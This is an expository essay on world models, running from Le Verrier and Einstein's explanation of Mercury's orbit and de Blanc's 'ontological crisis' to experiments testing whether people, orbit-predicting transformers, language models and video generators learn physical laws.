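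Le Verrier later found a problem with Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun slowly moves around the orbit, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. After he accounted for their pull, a small movement remained, which astronomers later measured at 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of smaller bodies closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades for the planet, which they named Vulcan, and a few wrongly reported seeing it.

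In 1894 Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury's orbit by changing Newton's law of gravity. If gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, the orbit would turn by the observed amount. But Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury, and more accurate calculations of the moon's orbit soon ruled it out.

In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, makes an orbit turn by an extra angle of

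6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

on each circuit. Here *G* is the constant in Newton's law of gravitation, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the orbit, and *e* measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury the angle is about a tenth of an arcsecond, and 415 orbits per century bring the total to 43. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

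Le Verrier had reason to propose Vulcan, because the same method had already led to the discovery of Neptune. But astronomers can choose an unseen planet's mass and orbit to fit many different errors, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. The evidence for Neptune became much stronger when Galle saw it where the calculation had placed it, while no such observation ever confirmed Vulcan. An astronomer who considered only Newton's laws with different arrangements of planets would have had a misspecified model of Mercury, and could have kept adding planets indefinitely.

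Newton's laws are still accurate enough for finding Mercury in the evening sky or aiming artillery shells.

### When a new model leaves out what the agent wants

A space agency that wants to reach Mercury can keep its goal when it adopts general relativity, because the theory still has planets in it. Other revisions remove the thing a goal refers to, which Peter de Blanc called an *ontological crisis* in 2011. A model's *ontology* is the kinds of things that exist in it, such as atoms, tables or prices.

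Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. Imagine a robot built at that time to collect as much caloric as possible. When it learns that caloric does not exist, it could reasonably replace "caloric" with "heat" in its goal. But the old theory implied that rubbing two pieces of metal together could release only the limited caloric inside them, while under the new theory the robot can produce heat for as long as it keeps rubbing. Pursuing the translated goal may therefore lead the robot to a plan that its designers never considered.

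De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate an agent's goals from an old model to a new one. He represented each model as a set of states, with probabilities for how actions change them. The agent matches the new model's states to the old model's so that actions have effects as similar as possible in both, then uses this matching to transfer its values to the new model.

Suppose that in a robot's old model, tea is either hot or cold, and hot tea has a 50 per cent chance of going cold in any ten minutes. Under the robot's goal, hot tea is worth 10 points and cold tea none. In its new model, hot tea always becomes warm after ten minutes, and warm tea then has a 50 per cent chance of going cold in any ten minutes.

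The goal does not cover warm tea. But if the robot treats "warm" as "equally likely to be hot or cold", the two models make the same predictions at every step. For tea that starts hot, both give a 50 per cent chance of "hot" after ten minutes and 25 per cent after twenty. Warm tea is therefore worth 5 points. This translation is mathematically exact, but the person who wanted hot tea may think warm tea is worthless. Matching the models' predictions does not settle what someone would have wanted if they had known about the new model from the start.

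People's goals seem to survive many scientific revolutions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which describe things like friends and chairs. Physicists can replace their account of what chairs are made of without affecting anyone's desire to sit in one. *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of their account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also raises the question of what happens to values when the high-level model changes.

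That has happened to people too. Villagers who wanted protection from witches had to decide what to want once they learned that witches don't exist. They could drop the goal or decide that they had really wanted protection from disease and failed harvests, and the new model did not determine which they should choose.

### Is a library of models one big model?

Someone could object that an agent with many models has only one, because the models and the rule it uses to choose among them together take in questions and give out predictions, as any model does.

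This is true by definition. Laskey's weighted average, for example, is one model made from many. Wolpert's proofs apply to any such combination, so keeping many models does not let an agent escape the limits he proved.

But calling the library one model does not make it accurate. Hypotheses A and B, together with the rule for updating their odds, already form one model of the coin, yet the odds swing forever between near-certainty in A and near-certainty in B, both of which are false. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair fixes this because that hypothesis is true.

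Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent's models at different levels do not match perfectly and may seriously contradict one another. Sometimes a contradiction is harmless, because the simpler model is only an approximation, and sometimes it means that one of the models needs correcting. An agent that treats its collection of models as a single finished model has no reason to check which is the case.

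The rule for choosing a model must also take little computation. Cherniak notes that working out whether an inquiry is worthwhile is itself an inquiry, so an agent that always did this first would never begin. An agent that consulted every model before choosing one would use up the computation that small models save. AIXI consults every possible program, and no computer can run it.

A real agent's library of models also changes. In 1859 no astronomer had general relativity, so no rule for choosing among existing models could have picked the right theory of Mercury's orbit. We can define a larger model that includes every theory astronomers would later invent, but nobody in 1859 could have used it without inventing those theories first.

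## Experiments on the models that people and machines learn

Le Verrier and Einstein wrote their models down, but people have never written down most of the models they use. Someone who sees a stack of dishes leaning over a sink can tell that it may topple, even if they can't explain how they know. Psychologists study such judgements by comparing people's answers with those of a computer model. Computer scientists can study a neural network in the same way, and can also examine its internal workings.

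### Falling blocks

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people judge physical scenes, such as a stack of objects that might fall, with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental version of the program that makes objects fall and collide in a video game. On this account, a viewer estimates roughly where each object is, and the engine plays the scene forward from several slightly different starting arrangements. The viewer's estimate of the chance that the stack will fall is the share of runs in which it does.

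In one experiment, people looked at a tower of blocks and judged whether it would fall, and in which direction. In another, they saw a table holding several towers of red and green blocks, learned where something would strike the table, and judged whether more red or more green blocks would fall off. A single computer model matched people's answers in five tasks. According to *Life and Understanding*, the model combined a standard program for simulating solid objects with random variation and rough calculation.

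Random variation in a viewer's estimates can explain why a stable tower sometimes looks about to fall. Suppose a tower has three joints, and at each one the weight above is balanced 2 millimetres inside the edge of the block below. If the viewer's estimates of position have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, the weight at any one joint will seem to lie beyond the edge in about 31 per cent of simulated runs. At least one joint fails in about two thirds of the runs, so the viewer expects a fall. An exact simulation from the true positions would leave the tower standing.

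*Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) extends the idea to liquids by treating them as collections of particles and cites preliminary evidence that the same method works for sand. It does not settle whether people switch to simpler reasoning when a simulation becomes too demanding.

### Reasoning without simulation

Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, argue that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physical things. In one of their examples, anyone can tell that an eel in a closed fish tank will stay there, but a simulation would have to include how eels swim, which most people don't know. In another, an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in the wrong city. The owner can be sure that the shirt packed in it is still inside,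 although nobody could simulate a journey they know nothing about. People can reach both conclusions from the rule that things stay in a closed container.

People also make mistakes that an accurate simulation would avoid. When asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after the string is cut, many people drew the wrong general shape. They did much better at placing a bucket to catch the weight, even though one simulation could answer both questions. People make basic errors about balance beams too, which obey the same laws as towers of blocks.

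Davis and colleagues report that participants in their experiments sometimes judged two events more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. Random sampling cannot explain this mistake, because if a ball hits a wall and then a block in 20 out of 100 simulated runs, it hits the block in at least 20 of them.

Supporters of simulation can reply in part that simplifying a simulation can produce errors like those people make, as *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) notes. The paper presents evidence that people have a mental resource specifically for physical reasoning, but accepts that this resource might apply general rules instead of running simulations. *When it all falls down* (2020) found that physical reasoning involves more than spatial skills or working memory.

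The pendulum results count strongly against a single engine that answers every question. The block experiments are better evidence for simulation, but people might also learn to recognise an unstable tower on sight, as they learn to recognise a cat.

Even a person with a physics engine would have to decide what to simulate. Davis and colleagues point out that a pendulum's weight can be treated as a point and its string as a fixed length if the only question is how it swings. That model is useless if the string tangles or starts to unravel. A person might have several engines for different cases, but choosing between them would itself take physical reasoning.

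### A network trained on planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and also apply to falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data scored above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming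 the planets had not moved.

The researchers tested what the network had learned by giving it a few examples of a new quantity and seeing how it predicted the rest. They chose quantities that depend only on the planets' state, meaning their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are all that Newton's laws need. A network that relied on those laws would give similar answers for similar states. Across 100 small sets of examples, this network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

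The researchers also asked the network for the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. After further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network still predicted the rest poorly. The team then trained it on forces from thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple method that knew the true masses and positions made the predictions instead, the program found Newton's law all five times.

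A light planet's orbit is the same whatever its mass, so a model cannot infer the force from the orbit alone. This could have made the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues largely avoided the problem. For our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that its mass dropped out, and in the larger test they supplied two true forces from every system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

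Vafa's team ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten of the corresponding force values, and had to fill in the rest. The models weren't told that the values were forces. Most of their answers were poor. Language models can recite Newton's law, so the test measured whether they would apply it unprompted. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa stresses that his team asked only whether such systems had so far moved from prediction to world models, not whether they could.

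The network was trained only to predict positions, which did little to make it learn about forces. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, applies to agents that succeed at many different goals. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello, which nearly always chose legal moves. When the team trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one, so the network had learned enough about the board to do its original task.

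### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and given each value a code unrelated to the others. The network therefore had to learn which values were next to each other, and Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly done so.

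The rounding also hid most of the effect of gravity. The 7,000 values were spaced at intervals of about 1.4 per cent of the Earth's distance from the sun. In a week, the sun's gravity shifts the Earth by about that much from where its previous motion would have taken it. It shifts Jupiter by only about a twenty-seventh as much, so a few of Jupiter's rounded weekly positions reveal almost nothing about the force on it.

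Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions it could use. Under Newton's laws, two are enough:

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(before) + **a**(Δ*t*)²

Here **r** is the planet's position, **a** is its acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the planet's previous motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun.

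The researchers measured how closely simple combinations of the network's internal values matched the forces on the planet or the dimensions of its ellipse, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Past positions available | Match with forces | Match with the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long record of past positions apparently fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, while one given only two positions calculates something close to Newton's force. The network with the longer record predicts better because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to errors in single positions.

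This is a good explanation of why an accurate predictor might not represent forces, but the experiment was easier than the original one. All the planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the original data the sun's mass varied, and two positions are not enough to calculate that mass. Liu and colleagues also had to know what to look for inside the network, and the network never output a law.

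They suspect that a force-based network would perform better in situations unlike those it was trained on. This is plausible, because a passing star would pull a planet off its ellipse, but the law of gravity would still hold. For a single planet and its sun, however, the ellipse is a correct model.

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained networks to solve Rubik's Cubes, and trained some of them to predict the cube's state as well as the next move. The researchers could read the state more accurately from inside the networks trained to predict it, and those networks also improved more with later training, especially on harder cubes. When the amount of data was fixed, using only a small part of it for this preliminary training worked best.

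### Language models in a room with altered physics

A more recent test let AI systems choose their own experiments. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes. In 14 of the 15 versions of the room, one law of physics was different. In one of these, two balls rose into the air whenever they were close together. Nobody told the models to look for anything unusual. They had up to 100 turns to push and throw objects and build instruments. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported every claim with experiments. Another language model judged the reports.

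GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of 42 runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 7 runs, but its reports never passed the check on evidence.

Under one of the altered laws, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been switching between red and blue. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, which would turn both blue if they were switching. Both stayed red, so the balls were swapping.

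The models often failed because they did not follow up on odd observations. In one room, a force drove the red ball north but paused whenever the model pushed or threw an object. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again but continued with its planned tests. GPT-6-Astra postponed its next test to investigate, and found the law.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, it made 12 discoveries instead of 7. Part of the difficulty was therefore noticing that something was wrong, although the numbers are small. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

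Models also reported laws that did not exist. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36 per cent of reports for false or unsupported claims. One model concluded that a grey floor tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

### Video models

Video generators can produce convincing films of moving objects. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether these generators learn the laws of motion, using simulated films of balls that moved at a steady speed, collided or flew through the air. The generators' predictions were almost perfect for sizes and speeds within the range of the training films. The errors were much larger outside that range, and bigger networks and more films did not remove them. Training on more combinations of familiar objects did improve predictions for new combinations.

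The generators seemed to imitate the most similar training film, and they matched colour before size, speed or shape. A ball could turn into a square if the training films showed only squares in that colour. The researchers had written the laws of the simulated world, so they could tell that the generators had not learned those laws.

Developers can also build a law into the model, as *LaWM* (2026) does with the principle of least action. To apply the principle to a thrown ball, we subtract the ball's potential energy from its kinetic energy at each moment and add up the results over the flight. A tiny change to the path the ball actually takes leaves this total almost unchanged. *LaWM* describes a system that finds an object in real video, estimates its energies and the forces on it, and uses the principle to calculate where the object goes next. One model handles twelve kinds of motion,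 and building in the principle did not make it less accurate.

This is evidence that a known law can help a video model, but the system did not have to discover the law. Learned weather models, by contrast, forecast well without such a law built in.

### One representation for all the senses

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes a unified model with a single internal representation for all the senses, which a system could turn into pictures, predicted states or suggested actions as needed. It argues that only the internet currently has enough varied examples of physical events, and that robots will not collect as many themselves in the foreseeable future. A shared representation could let a robot use what a network has learned from ordinary videos.

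The proposal defines a world model as a compressed account of how the physical world changes, built with limited computing power, rather than a complete model of physics. The representation should keep causes and physical constraints and drop details, such as lighting, that do not matter to the task.

In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm, all with the same parameters. One network can therefore hold the knowledge needed for many tasks, but it may not have one coherent model. The orbit network was also a single network, and its answers implied five different laws of gravity.

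Researchers can test a model's coherence by asking about the same fact in different ways. The orbit network's predicted positions imply a pull towards the sun that closely follows Newton's law, but the forces it predicts do not match those positions. People fail a similar test when they place the bucket correctly but draw the pendulum's path incorrectly.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes tests of this kind for AI agents that use tools and memory. An experimenter could insert a fact that contradicts later information and see whether the agent notices without being prompted. They could also increase the delay between when the agent learns something and when it needs it. To test whether an agent combines its sources, they could give it both an image and a text, then check whether it does better than with either alone. The paper leaves these experiments to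 future work.

Such tests measure how an agent behaves, so they may not show whether it has a single internal model. An agent could pass with many separate models and a checker that finds contradictions between them. The difference might not matter to someone who has to rely on the agent's answers.

### Separate models and how to choose among them

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who describes common sense as a collection of models of what is likely, plausible or impossible. Several proposals from 2026 divide the work of modelling the world in a similar way.

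World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts systems by what they produce. Renderers produce pictures, simulators produce states of the world, and planners produce actions. A renderer can make a city that looks perfect from a drone but can't be driven through. A simulator for training robots needs correct shapes and forces, because the robots will collide with the simulated objects.

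This is only a weak argument for separate models. World Labs, a company that builds such systems, accepts that all three kinds rely on the same knowledge of geometry and physics. A model that can draw a cup from any angle should in principle also be able to predict what happens when someone pushes it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory objects that the taxonomy classifies outputs and does not cover how to build the shared knowledge.

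*From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) makes a stronger argument for dividing the work, rather than having one model predict every possible future and control every motor. In a robot, a general reasoning model would choose the physical change to bring about, such as moving a cup to a shelf. Other components could keep the robot steady and operate its particular motors. Engineers could then replace the motor controller and still test how well the reasoning model predicts.

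In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 400 works and rank systems by what they can do with their models. A "predictor" forecasts one step ahead. A "simulator" links many steps to compare plans. An "evolver" collects new evidence and revises its model when predictions keep failing. For example, a robot cook that learned to boil food at sea level would undercook it in the mountains. A predictor or simulator would keep making this mistake, while an evolver could add air pressure to its model.

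Chu and colleagues also distinguish physical, digital, social and scientific settings, because a falling cup, a web page and a conversation are subject to different constraints. One system can work at all three levels and in several settings, so the ranking does not require a separate network for each level.

In *Physically Viable World Models*, Bhatt, Topcu and Kumar (2026) argue for assembling a new model for each question about the effects of an action. They recommend "the simplest model that preserves the distinctions relevant to the query". To predict how long a pan of water will take to heat, a robot could use the heat-capacity formula. To predict whether the water will spill when the robot carries the pan, it would need to model the motion of the water's surface and could usually ignore the temperature. A program they call an orchestrator would choose the level of detail and combine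 learned parts with ordinary equations. People could then check each part separately.

The orchestrator's task is the hardest, because it must select which details matter before it has a model to test them with. If it leaves out the motion of the water's surface, for example, it will build a model that cannot predict a spill. Davis and colleagues raise the same difficulty for people, who might have several physics engines.
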